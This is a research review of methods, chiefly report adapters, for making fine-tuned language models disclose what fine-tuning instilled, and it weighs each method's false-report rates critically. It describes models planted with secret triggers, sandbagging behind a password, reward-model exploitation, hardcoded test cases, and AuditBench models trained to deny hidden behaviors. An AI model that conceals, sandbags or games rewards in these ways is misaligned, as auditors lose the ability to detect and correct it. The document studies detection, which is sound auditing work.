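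Goel and colleagues attribute the failure to their small, uniform training data and expect broader training to help. Later report adapters, trained on many kinds of behavior, do transfer further, so the failure isn't inherent to the method. It still limits what the scores of 4.22 and 4.76 can show about models' knowledge of their own training.

### Why the codes stayed hidden

The team also trained report adapters on the same topic models to answer with the secret three-digit code instead of the topic. The adapters gave no correct codes for 100 test models from each of five original models. Random guessing would average half a correct code in 500 attempts and would produce none about 61 percent of the time. If the adapters could find the whole code at all, their success rate was probably below 0.6 percent.

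Goel and colleagues suggest that a trigger may be inherently harder to find than the behavior it sets off. They compare the model to a short program that computes a hash of its input, a value that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The program prints "yes" if the hash matches a stored value and "no" otherwise. Anyone who reads the program can see that it may print "yes", but can't work out which input would make it do so. Similarly, a model might only need to activate a form of its hidden behavior to report it, but to report the trigger it would have to run its trigger detector backwards.

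They call this partly speculative and acknowledge that finding triggers may not be harder. The analogy seems too strong for this case. There are only 1,000 possible codes, so an investigator who knew the format could try them all and check the outputs for basketball. A rank-1 adapter learned the detector from 270 questions, so the detector is presumably much simpler than a hash function. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, training helped the models identify their triggers.

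Another possibility is that a report adapter can bring out only what fine-tuning trained the model to write. The topic appeared in the replies that the models learned to produce, but the code appeared only in the user's messages, which they learned to recognize. This resembles the reversal curse, since the models had learned to go from code to topic but not from topic to code. *Introspection Adapters* describes a similar case, in which models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. With a report adapter, they often disclosed that they complied but did not mention the cipher, whose name had appeared only in the user's messages during fine-tuning.

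The distinction also matters for documents. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) used much the same design to recover skill documents, which are instructions for handling a kind of task. They trained a second adapter to make a model write out the document behind its first adapter. The second adapter recovered 80 to 93 percent of the written instructions in 41 documents from a public benchmark when the first had been trained to print the document. It recovered 1 to 2 percent when the first had been trained only on answers that the document had shaped, although those models did follow many of the instructions.

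Some of that gap arises because the team had trained the writing adapters only on first adapters that had stored the document. A writing adapter trained on first adapters that had not stored it still recovered only about 7 percent, but it had just 45 examples and memorized them. A lack of examples is less likely to explain the failure in the code experiment, which had 4,660 training models. Researchers could compare the two explanations for that failure by fine-tuning new topic models to predict the user's messages as well as the replies. If a report adapter could then name the code, the earlier failure was due to what the models had learned to write; otherwise, the difficulty of reversing a detector would become a more likely explanation.

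### Missing information or no way to express it

When a model gives a wrong answer to the plain question, either its weights don't contain the information or the model doesn't use it in its answer. In both of Goel and colleagues' experiments, the weights did contain it. o4-mini could usually recover the main idea of the headlines from stories written by the news models that never named them. The topic models brought up their topics in ordinary conversation when the message included the code.

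The topic models failed partly because their fine-tuning penalized them for departing from the original model's answers when there was no code, and "What topic were you trained on?" was asked without the code. Adding the code raised the average for Qwen3-4B to 3.28 with no report adapter. But a model that mentions basketball in every reply will probably mention it here too, so the higher average may reflect the trained habit rather than an answer about training.

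The news models' score of 1.00 is more informative because they had no reason to hide anything. Their fine-tuning linked the event to a single prompt, which was very different from a question about training. The 20 reworded questions sometimes succeeded, with 14 percent of Qwen3-4B's results scoring 4 or 5. But these questions asked for a summary of news stories, so some may also have triggered the storytelling habit.

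The information can also be present in a form that nobody can read. In an earlier attempt, Goel and colleagues trained a soft prompt, a series of numerical vectors used in place of words, to make the original model behave like a fine-tuned one. The soft prompt reproduced the behavior, but when they tried to interpret its vectors, they found no resemblance to the trained change or the trigger. Other traces are easier to read. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that simple tools could reveal the subject of narrow fine-tuning from how it shifts a model's activations.

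*Introspection Adapters* argues that report adapters draw out an ability the model already has. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 report adapter on a single layer did 69 percent as well as a rank-16 one on every layer. Adding one constant vector at a single layer multiplied the rate of correct descriptions by about 2.4, though from a low starting point. Because the vector is the same for every model, the content of those descriptions must come from the fine-tuned model, and the vector can only change how the model uses it. In line with the rank-1 result, Goel and colleagues found that the rank of the report adapter, from 1 to 128, made little difference on their rank-1 topic models.

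This is good evidence that the missing part was a way to express the information, but weaker evidence that the model already had the ability to report on its *training*. The report adapter might only make the model name whatever subject is most prominent in its activations, and normal use doesn't require the model to connect that subject with having been trained on it.

### Whether the answer is the model's own report

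Goel and colleagues describe their method in two ways. Either the report adapter gives a fine-tuned model the ability to describe itself, or the original model plus the report adapter is an interpreter that describes weight differences added to it. In terms of weights,

(W + BᵢAᵢ) + BA = (W + BA) + BᵢAᵢ.

The left side is the self-describing model and the right side is the interpreter. They are the same network and give the same answers, so testing the answers cannot distinguish the two descriptions.

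There is a case for calling the answer the model's own. The fine-tuned model supplies the content, and nearly all of the computation uses its original weights. A report can also be the model's own even if the model had to learn how to give it. Children learn to say "my tooth aches" from adults who correct them, but they still report their own pain.

But the topic adapter was useless for headlines, whereas a child who has learned to report a toothache can usually report an earache too. The skill also comes from outside the model, because researchers trained the report adapter on thousands of other copies and then attached it to this one, which gave a wrong answer without it. Someone talking to an ordinary chatbot can't do this without the weights and a large collection of related models with known answers, so the relevant result for them is the plain question's score of 1.00.

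In the discussion under Goel and colleagues' post on the method, a reader suggested that the report adapter first imitates the trigger and then makes the model name whatever concept comes up. One of the team replied that this was close to their own intuition. The reader proposed testing this by taking a model with no fine-tuning, altering its activations so that it tends to talk about some subject, and adding the report adapter. If the model then claimed that it had been trained on that subject, the claim would be false, and the model's correct answers about real fine-tuning would look more like descriptions of whatever concept came up than reports of where the concept came from.

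The published experiments can't settle this, because every test model had a real topic or headline. Measuring the false-alarm rate would require models that had none. The team also warns in its post that the answers aren't guaranteed to be correct and that models can make things up.

Another disagreement is whether the model has privileged access to what it was fine-tuned on, or whether an outside observer could learn as much. Goel and colleagues hold that, given their experimental setup, any information about a weight difference must be privileged internal knowledge. This is right in the sense that the model can't get the answer from the prompt. But an observer who has the weights also has a good deal of evidence, and can generate a story and summarize it, as the baseline did.

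Reading the weights without running the model also works for some purposes. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to predict attributes of an adapter from its weights alone. Swadha and colleagues matched each of 37 adapters to the correct skill document among 237 candidates using only the weights. Writing out the documents' contents was harder, and their best weights-only method recovered about 22 percent of the key instructions, compared with 39 to 44 percent when they ran the model with a trained writing adapter.

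With current methods, running the fine-tuned model is therefore the better way to find out what its weight difference contains. This is an advantage of using the model as an instrument, which anyone with the weights can do. *Introspection Adapters* leaves open whether its method produces introspection in the strict sense, which would require the model to report facts about itself that can't be derived from its training data. The headline for a hundred training stories is not such a fact, because anyone who had the stories could write it.

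## Report adapters tested on unfamiliar models

The report adapter for hidden topics could not recover headlines, and the one for headlines could not name topics. Someone examining an unknown fine-tuned model usually doesn't know what kind of change to look for, so a report adapter is much more useful if it works on models unlike those it was trained on. When there is nothing unusual to report, or the adapter can't bring out what is there, the model often confidently describes something else instead of correctly answering "nothing unusual" or "I don't know".

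Most reports in these experiments describe a behavior instead of a document, so a report is false here if it describes a behavior that fine-tuning did not produce.

### Eight kinds of behavior and two stages of training

*Introspection Adapters* applies the idea behind Diff Interpretation Tuning to a larger model and much more varied fine-tuning. The team prepared 682 behaviors in eight categories and fine-tuned a separate copy of the original model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, on each.

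| Category | Behaviors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools whatever the subject |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds a made-up time |
| Triggered behaviors | 100 | Introduces errors, but only when fixing spelling |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Downplays fire risks |
| Benign roles | 100 | Acts as a safety-minded medical expert |
| Simple rules | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
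| Harmful behavior, usually among harmless quirks | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 28 | Answers math questions correctly only with a password |

For most categories, the team told a model to show the behavior, collected its replies, and discarded those that didn't show it. They also tried to remove easy clues. In the simple-rules category, for example, they had another model rewrite the replies so that none stated the rule. The rare quirks appeared in only 6 to 15 percent of the training examples.

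The team then trained one report adapter for all of these models in two stages. The first stage was supervised training, similar to Goel and colleagues', on questions such as "Are there unique behaviors you display only on specific prompts?" with the correct description as the answer.

The second stage aimed to reduce false reports. The team held back a tenth of the models from the first stage, had the adapter describe each one several times, and had a judge score each description from 1 to 10. They then trained the adapter on pairs of descriptions to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. The better description had to score at least 7, and the worse one at least 2 points lower. Some pairs contrasted the true description with a description of an unrelated behavior. This stage increased the share of correct descriptions, which the team attributes to fewer invented behaviors.

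However, no training pair has a bland answer preferred over a false one. A bland answer such as "I try to be helpful" scores about 3 and a false report scores 1 or 2, but the preferred answer in each pair must score at least 7. The fine-tuned models also all had a behavior to report, so the adapter was never trained to answer "nothing unusual".

### Results on AuditBench

AuditBench is a collection of 56 fine-tuned models for testing ways to discover hidden behavior. Each model has one of 14 concerning behaviors, such as deferring to the user's opinions, opposing AI regulation or covertly promoting a country's interests. The models are also trained not to admit the behavior when questioned. In the standard test, another language model acts as an investigator. It chats with the fine-tuned model, uses the tool being tested, and then makes ten guesses about the behavior. The investigation succeeds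 if any guess is right.

The investigator succeeded 59 percent of the time with the report adapter, 53 percent with the next-best tool, and 44 percent with the best tool that examines the model's internal workings. This was a good result, because the adapter had not been trained on models that had learned to deny their behavior. But a successful investigation can include nine wrong guesses, so the 59 percent success rate is weak evidence of how often a single report is right.

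The team also found that 50 of the 56 models gave at least one correct description with the adapter. This measure is also lenient, because each model answered many questions. For two of the behaviors, the paper reports that an adapter with only the first stage of training gave correct answers 22 and 26 percent of the time. The judge also accepted descriptions that were only broadly right, such as "I have issues with response length" for a model that gave very long replies.

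AuditBench used transcripts to instill half of the behaviors and synthetic documents to instill the other half. The transcripts are sample conversations in which an assistant shows the behavior, while the documents present the behavior as a fact about the model. To report its behavior correctly, a model trained on documents may only have to recall what they said about it, as when GPT-3 learned from descriptions how Pangolin replies. A model trained on transcripts has to describe a pattern that it saw only in examples. However, the adapter was trained on models that had learned from sample replies, so the document-trained models were less similar to its training examples.

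The averages of 59 and 53 percent combine both kinds of model, so they don't show how the adapter did on each. However, the adapter produced a correct description for 50 of the 56 models. There were 28 models of each kind, so even if all six failures were in one group, it was correct for 22 of the 28 in that group. Its success was therefore not limited to recalling statements from documents or to models trained in the familiar way.

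The team also tried the adapter on a model with many related behaviors. Its developers had used documents and sample conversations to teach it 52 habits that exploit the errors of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. With the adapter attached, the model's answers to 100 general questions disclosed 16 of the habits, compared with 2 without the adapter. The model had not learned one of the 16 directly but had generalized to it from the others. The answers never mentioned trying to raise reward scores, which was the habits' common aim. The adapter had been trained to name only one behavior per model, which may explain this failure.

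### Behavior that was there from the start

If a report adapter detects what fine-tuning changed, it should miss behavior the model had before fine-tuning. The team tested this with two AuditBench behaviors. They took a model that had one of the behaviors, fine-tuned copies of it to have other behaviors as well, and trained a report adapter on those copies. No description of the older behavior appeared in the adapter's training, although every copy had it.

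When the team attached the adapter to the starting model itself, 8 percent of its answers correctly described the older behavior in one case and 10 percent in the other. When fine-tuning had added the same behaviors after the adapter's training, the rates were 22 and 26 percent. Without an adapter, they were zero. The adapter was therefore better at reporting recent additions, but it also worked without a weight difference. A correct report such as "I hardcode test cases" is evidence that the model has this habit, but only weak evidence that the latest fine-tuning added it.

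### Model size, variety and the smallest adapters

The team considers model size the most important reason their adapter transferred further than Goel and colleagues' did. They trained adapters on three sizes of Qwen3 and tested them on new behaviors from the familiar categories. The share of correct answers rose from 37.7 percent for the model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3 percent for the one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10 percent at every size, and larger models were no more likely to describe their behavior.

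Training on more categories of behavior also helped, though mainly with new behaviors from the training categories. On these, Qwen3-14B adapters trained on a single category answered correctly 20.5 percent of the time, and an adapter trained on seven did so 64.4 percent of the time. On AuditBench, accuracy rose from 1.9 percent with one category to 10.0 percent with five and then leveled off. Accuracy on new behaviors from familiar categories is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy on unfamiliar categories.

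The mix of training categories also affected the adapter's reports. With Llama 3.3 70B, adding the benign roles to the training set lowered the average rate of correct reports about misaligned AuditBench models from 40.5 percent to 25.6 percent. The team suggests that training on so many harmless models made the adapter less likely to predict harm. In signal detection terms, this may be a stricter criterion with no loss of sensitivity. If so, some of the original 40.5 percent came from a general tendency to report harm. Testing this would require having both adapters describe harmless models, to see whether false reports of harm fell by a similar proportion.

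The success of the rank-1 report adapter for Qwen3-14B also depended on its layer. It worked better in the middle of the network than near the beginning or in the later layers. The team's explanation is that the small adapter switches the model into describing itself, which has to happen early enough for later layers to produce the description.

### What the adapter says when it has no right answer

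*Introspection Adapters* acknowledges a high rate of false reports. When a model has none of the kinds of behavior the adapter was trained on, the adapter still tends to name behaviors from its training set. This happens especially often with the original model, which has no fine-tuning to report.

A report adapter trained on sandbagging was tested on two models from an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute. In that exercise, one team had trained the models to sandbag, and another team had failed to identify them reliably with ten methods. With the adapter, 33.0 percent of the two models' answers claimed some form of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8 percent for AuditBench models that did not sandbag.

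The details were mostly wrong. A typical answer was "I will answer current events questions incorrectly unless a password is included", which describes the models the adapter was trained on, not the two being tested. The adapter may have detected something like sandbagging and described it in the only form it had been trained to report. But the team warns that the two models may share some incidental feature with the sandbagging models in the training set. The team had no harmless version of Llama 3.3 70B to use as a control.

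One way to catch false reports might be to ask the model again in a different format. In a separate experiment, the team trained an adapter on yes/no questions, some of which described a behavior and asked whether the model had it. The adapter answered these behavior questions correctly more than 90 percent of the time. But yes/no answers are an independent check only if they are wrong on different models than the original reports are, and an adapter that wrongly suggests sandbagging in one format could well do the same in the other.

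### A base-rate example

False reports are a bigger problem when few models have the behavior. Suppose an auditor attaches the adapter to 1,000 fine-tuned models, of which 10 sandbag, and asks each one a single question. At the rates above, 33.0 percent of the sandbagging models and 15.8 percent of the others would report sandbagging. The auditor should expect about 3 true reports and 156 false ones, so only around 2 percent of the reports would be true.

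In general, if p is the share of models with the behavior, H the rate of correct reports and F the rate of false ones, then

P(behavior | report) = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F).

| Share of models that sandbag | Chance that a claim of sandbagging is true |
|---|---|
| 50% | 68% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 1% | 2% |

In every row, a claim of sandbagging multiplies the odds that the model sandbags by 33.0/15.8, or about 2.1. That could help an auditor decide which models to examine first, but the evidence is far too weak to establish that a particular model sandbags when sandbagging is rare. At a base rate of 1 percent, the false-report rate would have to fall to about 0.33 percent, or one answer in 300, for a single claim to be right half the time.

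The 15.8 percent rate is an average across the other models, and a harmless model could make the false claim 30 percent of the time. Asking that model more questions would not lower its rate. The auditor would therefore need to know how much the rate varies among harmless models, which takes many such models to measure. If all the other models made the claim at the same 15.8 percent rate, asking each model 100 questions would help a great deal, because 33 claims in 100 would then be very unlikely by chance.

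### An adapter for each model

An adapter trained once and shared across models may fail on a model that differs too much from those it was trained on. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) instead train a separate adapter, called SAR (Stabilized Adapter for self-Report), for each model they question. Training it does not require a collection of other models with known behaviors, but it does require the questioned model's fine-tuning data.

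SAR's training minimizes

L = L_CE + λ_A L_A + λ_S L_S,

where λ_A and λ_S set the weight of the second and third terms.

- **L_CE** is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. It trains the model to respond to general questions, such as "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?", with openings such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is that, in some replies, I". None of the 37 examples mentions a particular behavior.
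- **L_A** pulls the model's activations towards a "behavior direction" v while it answers. At each of eight layers, the penalty is max(0, η − cos(h, v)), where h is the activation and η is 0.2. A cosine similarity of 0.05 therefore costs 0.15, and one of 0.2 or more costs nothing.
- **L_S** keeps the model describing the behavior instead of performing it. The penalty is max(0, τ − cos(h, s)), where τ is a threshold for each layer. The direction s comes from 168 pairs of replies, in which one reply mentions a language or style in plain English and the other uses it.

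To find v, Kutsyk and Zieliński run the fine-tuned model on up to 500 prompts from its training data and on the same number of ordinary prompts. They record the activations just before the reply to each prompt would begin, then subtract the average for the ordinary prompts from the average for the training prompts.

For a model trained to switch to French, removing any term lowered the share of correct reports. In one set of runs, the full method gave correct reports in English in 16.6 percent of answers, compared with 4.8 percent without L_A and 5.2 percent without L_S. Without L_CE there were no correct reports, because the model wrote 498 of its 500 answers in French.

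### Where the shared adapter failed

Kutsyk and Zieliński compared SAR with the shared adapter on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behavior and one control. They asked each of 100 general questions five times and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers named the behavior. The last column gives the shared adapter's success rate.

| Fine-tuning data | Behavior to report | Shared adapter |
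|---|---|---|
| French replies after a secret marker | Switches to French | 0% |
| French phrases when the prompt contains some French | Inserts French phrases | 100% |
| Terminal-style replies when the prompt contains a personal aside | Formats replies as terminal sessions | 100% |
| Word-counting tasks reworded as requests for cooperation | Phrases things as requests for cooperation | Almost 0% |
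| Confidently wrong answers to trivia questions | Gives false answers | 8% |
| Fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and safe recipes for other dishes | Gives harmful advice | 37% |
| Former German cities in response to numbers | Brings up German nationalism or the imperial and Nazi past | 33% |
| Ordinary replies written by people (control) | Gives unusually thorough answers | 36% |

SAR's average success rate was 66 percent, compared with 39 percent for the shared adapter. SAR succeeded on 90 percent of questions for the model that switched to French, but only 13 percent for the one trained on German cities. It also averaged 62 percent across four versions of Gemma 4 12B.

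For the models that switched to French and that asked for cooperation, at least 99 percent of the shared adapter's answers confidently described the wrong behavior. Over all eight models, 59 percent of its answers were false reports of this kind, compared with 29 percent for SAR. Kutsyk and Zieliński say that SAR roughly halves the rate, but they also had four people and two AI models check a sample of the automatic labels, and according to those raters the rate fell by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.7.

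SAR's own rate is still high, and L_CE is a likely reason. It trains every model to begin by admitting that something is unusual, even when nothing is. The control doesn't fully test this, because it also has a trait to report. Without an adapter, the control model already called itself thorough on 55 percent of questions, as many assistants would. SAR raised this to 72 percent, and the shared adapter lowered it to 36 percent, mostly because the model named invented quirks instead.

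The shared adapter's score also depended on how the model had been fine-tuned. For the model that inserted French phrases, the shared adapter scored 100 percent when the fine-tuning adapter had rank 16 and covered every layer, like the adapters in the shared adapter's own training set. It scored 10 percent when the fine-tuning adapter had rank 64 and was trained on the same data with different settings. The model that switched to French did poorly with both setups. With the rank-16 setup, it named its behavior on 27 percent of questions without the shared adapter and on 13 percent with it, so the shared adapter seems to have replaced some correct reports with false ones.

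Both methods often report a made-up trigger even when they get the behavior right. An answer might correctly say that the model switches to French but wrongly say that a Spanish greeting triggers the switch. The scoring ignores the trigger, so this answer counts as correct. An auditor who tried the Spanish greeting would see nothing unusual and might wrongly dismiss the report.

### Whether SAR only passes on its training data

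SAR uses the fine-tuning data to make a model describe its fine-tuning, which raises two objections. The answer in the report might come from the prompts used to compute v rather than from the fine-tuned model. Also, an auditor who has the data can read it instead of using SAR.

Kutsyk and Zieliński reply that the reports go beyond the data. For the model trained on wrong trivia answers, an automatic judge classed 420 of SAR's 500 answers as broad, meaning that they described a general tendency such as "On some questions, I tend to say things that are not true". The shared adapter gave no broad reports for this model. The count of 420 is probably much too high, since human and AI raters upheld only about 30 percent of the reports the judge had classed as broad. If the same share applied here, about 126 would remain.

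Even a true broad report may not require any knowledge of the model. Every example in that dataset is a wrong answer to a trivia question, so anyone who read a few could guess that the model says false things. The German cities dataset is a better test, because it contains no nationalism and a reader might not expect the model to bring it up. On that dataset, SAR gave 13 broad reports in 500 answers, fewer than the shared adapter's 37.

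A control with a random direction addresses part of the objection. The researchers applied the same random rotation to all the behavior directions, which preserved their lengths and the angles between directions at different layers but destroyed their connection with the behavior. They then repeated the training for the model that switches to French, and none of the 500 answers was a correct report. The general questions, the admissions and the extra training are therefore not enough to produce the right answer, which depends on the direction of v.

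But v itself comes from the fine-tuning prompts, so this control can't separate what the prompts contribute from what the model learned. The researchers' own analysis splits v into three parts:

v = (change on training prompts) − (change on ordinary prompts) + (difference in the original model).

The first two are changes that fine-tuning made to the activations. The last is the difference between the original model's activations on the two sets of prompts, which exists without any fine-tuning. For the model that adds French phrases, many training prompts contain French, so the original model's activations could supply a good clue. Computing v from the original model alone would directly test whether SAR could produce correct reports from that clue.

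This doubt applies less to the model that switches to French. Its training prompts are in English, some with a meaningless marker in front, and only the replies are in French. Because v comes from activations recorded before the reply, its information about French has to come from what fine-tuning taught the model to do next, not from the prompts.

A test across training checkpoints supports this. Kutsyk and Zieliński saved the model at five points in a run of 160 steps and trained a separate SAR adapter for each. They measured how much more French the model produced with the marker than without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. This score was 0.00 at step 10 and 0.26 at step 100, and SAR succeeded on at most 8 percent of questions at both steps. From step 120, the score was at least 0.70 and SAR succeeded on more than half of the questions. SAR received the same fine-tuning data at every checkpoint,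 so a method that only passed on the data should have done about as well at step 10 as at the later checkpoints.

I think this is better evidence than the random direction, though it covers one behavior and one training run. At eight examples per step, the model had gone through all 500 training examples at least once by step 100, but the behavior was still weak and SAR could rarely make the model mention French. This shows that SAR reports what the model has learned to do, so the absence of a report is little evidence about which examples were in the training data.

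### Side effects that nobody planted

In all of these tests, somebody chose a behavior and trained it in. Ordinary fine-tuning can also change a model in ways its developers didn't intend, for example by making a customer-service model more willing to answer dangerous requests. Yoshida and colleagues tested whether report adapters can describe these unintended changes. They collected 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B from the public site Hugging Face. The models were built for purposes ranging from answering medical questions to talking like a pirate.

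Nobody had written down the side effects, so the team measured them. They gave each model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as malware and fraud, and had GPT-5.6 Luna score the replies from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The shift to report in each category was the difference between the fine-tuned model's average score and the original model's. A shift of less than 0.08 in either direction counted as "largely unchanged".

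The list of models includes research models trained on false facts and at least one whose name indicates insecure code. In most cases, though, the measured safety change that the adapter had to report was not the purpose of the fine-tuning.

The team also built a new kind of report adapter, the Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter or DAIA. They had objected that an ordinary report adapter can't separately process what the fine-tuning contributes at a given layer. With W for the original weights and BᵢAᵢ for the weight difference, DAIA instead computes

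Wx + B[A₁ N(Wx) ; A₂ N(BᵢAᵢx)],

where N rescales its input and the semicolon joins two lists of numbers into one. The report adapter, made up of B, A₁ and A₂, receives the original layer's output and the fine-tuning's contribution as separate inputs. The fine-tuning's contribution no longer goes directly into the output as it does in normal use. This makes it harder to call the answer the fine-tuned model's own, because the network now looks more like the original model reading a weight difference.

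The table gives the percentage of answers that were correct about whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither. The adapters' training set included no models from the owners of the tested models, and none of the categories labeled "New".

| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer every time | 64.6 | 48.4 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
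| Plain question | 12.9 | 22.3 | 29.4 | 31.8 |
| Probe on activations | 66.4 | 45.0 | 50.9 | 47.1 |
| Ordinary report adapter | 71.6 | 47.0 | 52.7 | 43.6 |
| DAIA | 72.6 | 56.3 | 60.6 | 51.9 |

DAIA has the highest figure in every column, but this can mean little. In the first row, for Gemma on new categories, it beat a constant answer by less than one point. Macro-F1 averages performance over the three possible answers, so a method scores poorly if it relies on the most common one. In the same test, DAIA's macro-F1 was 26.3, compared with 22.5 for the constant answer and 36.7 for the ordinary report adapter. DAIA was apparently giving the most common answer most of the time. With Qwen on new categories, DAIA beat the ordinary adapter on both measures, scoring 43.5 to 33.8 on macro-F1.

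The tests used only 12 new Qwen models and 9 new Gemma models, so a few unusual ones could change how the methods rank. The plain question did worse than random guessing partly because the scoring required one of five set phrases, such as "slightly riskier", which the models had not been trained to use. A probe that read the models' activations did better than DAIA on average when the models were familiar and the categories were new. Yoshida and colleagues accept that these scores don't show a clear practical advantage for report adapters over such a probe.

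They think adapters have an advantage over probes because adapters can write longer reports. GPT-5.6 Luna compared the replies of the original and fine-tuned models and wrote ten reference reports of 200 to 300 words for each model and category. It then judged how much of the reference material the adapters' reports covered and how many of their claims that material supported. On a combined score, both kinds of adapter did much better than the plain question, and DAIA did better than the ordinary adapter. The instructions for the reference reports ruled out speculation about training data or causes. An adapter trained on these reports therefore learns to say that a model has become more willing to help with malware, but isn't trained to say what in the fine-tuning caused the change.

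## What shows that a report depends on the training

A model fine-tuned on notices about lighthouses may answer "lighthouses" when researchers ask what it was trained on. The answer is correct, but the model could have guessed it, given a standard reply that happened to fit, or worked it out from its own writing. To conclude that the report depends on what training stored in the model, we need four premises:

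1. The model reports that its training texts were about lighthouses.
2. Researchers did train it on such texts.
3. Without that training, it would not have given this report.
4. The training affected the report through something stored in the weights that the model used directly. The model did not get the answer from cues in the question or by reading what it had just written.

Careful grading and record-keeping can usually establish the first two premises. The other two require comparisons with other models or changes to the model itself.

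### Whether there is a report, and whether it is true

A sentence that begins "I was trained on" may not be about the model that writes it. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) prompted a chat version of OLMo 2 to write its own diary, and it described an ordinary human day, so the "I" did not refer to a language model. A model fine-tuned on stories about an invented AI might likewise write "I was trained on ships' logs" because it is continuing a story. Researchers can look for this by asking in several formats. Šekrst found that removing the markers that show whose turn it is to speak changed the models' self-descriptions more than any rewording of the question.

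The second premise is ambiguous because "training something in" can refer to the texts or to their effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a business skills dataset that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 and that turned out to increase dishonesty. A report from the model that training had made it less honest would be right about the effect, but a report that its training texts were about lying would presumably be wrong about the contents. Researchers should decide whether they are asking about contents or effects before they grade the answers.

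### What the model would have said anyway

To test the third premise, researchers need a copy of the model that had different training. Let q be the rate at which the lighthouse model answers "lighthouses", and p the rate for a copy trained on something else. Of the lighthouse model's "lighthouses" answers, the share that it would not have given without its training is at least

(q − p) / q.

If q is 40 percent and p is 10 percent, at least three quarters of these answers depend on the training. If q is 60 percent and p is 50 percent, the minimum is only a sixth, even though all the answers are correct. The formula doesn't show which answers depend on the training.

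The rate p may be high because models have standard ways of describing themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar tested how much of a model's self-description is specific to that model. They used nine behavioral tests and 12 model setups from six companies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, separately for each academic subject. The researchers asked the model to predict these rates and correlated its predictions with the measured rates across subjects. They then asked it the same questions about capable AI systems in general. The table gives average correlations over all tests and models.

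| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI in general, shown the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, shown the exact test questions | 0.35 |
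| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

A model's answers about itself predicted its behavior no better than its answers about AI in general, and less well than other models' answers about themselves. A model's predictions from the test questions matched other models' behavior (0.25) almost as well as its own (0.27). The largest models were no better than smaller ones at identifying which tendencies were their own.

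On some tests, the models behaved so similarly that there was little for any of them to know about itself. On general knowledge questions, for example, only about 4 percent of the reliable variation was specific to one model. But on some tests in which the model acted as a customer service agent, the figure was about 97 percent, and the models still could not predict that variation well.

Asking about "you" rather than AI in general did lower the rates of harmful behavior that the models predicted, by an average of 15 percentage points when they had only a description. A model might similarly tend not to report pirated books in its training data, whether or not they were there.

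These results are about behavior, but the same comparison would work for training reports. Researchers could ask a model what it was trained on, ask it what a typical model of its kind was trained on, and ask other models the first question. Almost any model could correctly answer "yes" when asked whether it was trained on Wikipedia. A correct guess is less likely with planted documents, because nothing in a model's general knowledge of AI suggests a lighthouse at Tarn Skerry.

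The best comparison is a copy trained in exactly the same way on documents with different contents. Researchers could fine-tune one copy on lighthouse notices and another on windmill notices of the same length and style, then train two new copies with the contents swapped. If each copy names the subject of its own notices, neither a standard reply nor the wording of the question can explain the answers. The original model is a weaker comparison because fine-tuning on almost anything might make a model more likely to name some specific subject.

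A model's generic descriptions of itself can come from sentences that developers put in the training data. Šekrst searched the data of two open model families and found that statements denying consciousness were almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example dialogues used afterwards. The models were small, with at most 1.4 billion weights. An outsider could infer from such a denial that the data probably contained similar sentences, but the model hasn't reported this. The answer "I was trained on a wide range of internet text" may have the same origin. If so, it depends on a training sentence about the data, and the model would give the same answer if the rest of the data were different.

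### Installing self-knowledge by fine-tuning

If models lack specific knowledge of themselves, perhaps developers could train them to have it. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own measured behavior. The models learned to predict the recorded rates, but the fine-tuning also changed their behavior, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before the fine-tuning.

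The improvement was also narrow. Training on rates for whole situations improved predictions of such rates, but not predictions made from the exact test questions. Training on individual prompts helped models predict their answers to individual prompts, but not their general tendencies. The researchers suggest that a model computes its answer to a single prompt as it runs, so fine-tuning can connect a report to that computation, but no single run computes the model's average behavior over hundreds of prompts, so fine-tuning can only store that average as a fact to look up.

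Training reports avoid one of these problems, because later training cannot change what a document was, even if it weakens the document's trace. Stored answers are still a problem, since a model trained to say "my data included lighthouse notices" may only have memorized that sentence. To show that a model can report on its data, researchers have to test it on contents that were never paired with a correct report, as Goel and colleagues did by testing their report adapter on new models.

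### Privileged access

Even if training caused a report, the model had privileged access only if an outsider with the same evidence could not have given the same answer. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can notice in themselves without observing their own behavior.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) showed how easily a model can appear to have privileged access to its own states. The paper responds to Comşa and Shanahan, who proposed that a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. In their example, a model wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged whether its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, was high or low. Song and colleagues compare this to taking a sleeping person's temperature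 and showing them the thermometer when they wake. If the person correctly says they have a fever, their body temperature did cause the answer, but anyone else could have read the thermometer.

To test this, they asked four GPT and Gemini models to write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. They were also no more accurate about their own temperature than other models that read the same sentence and prompt.

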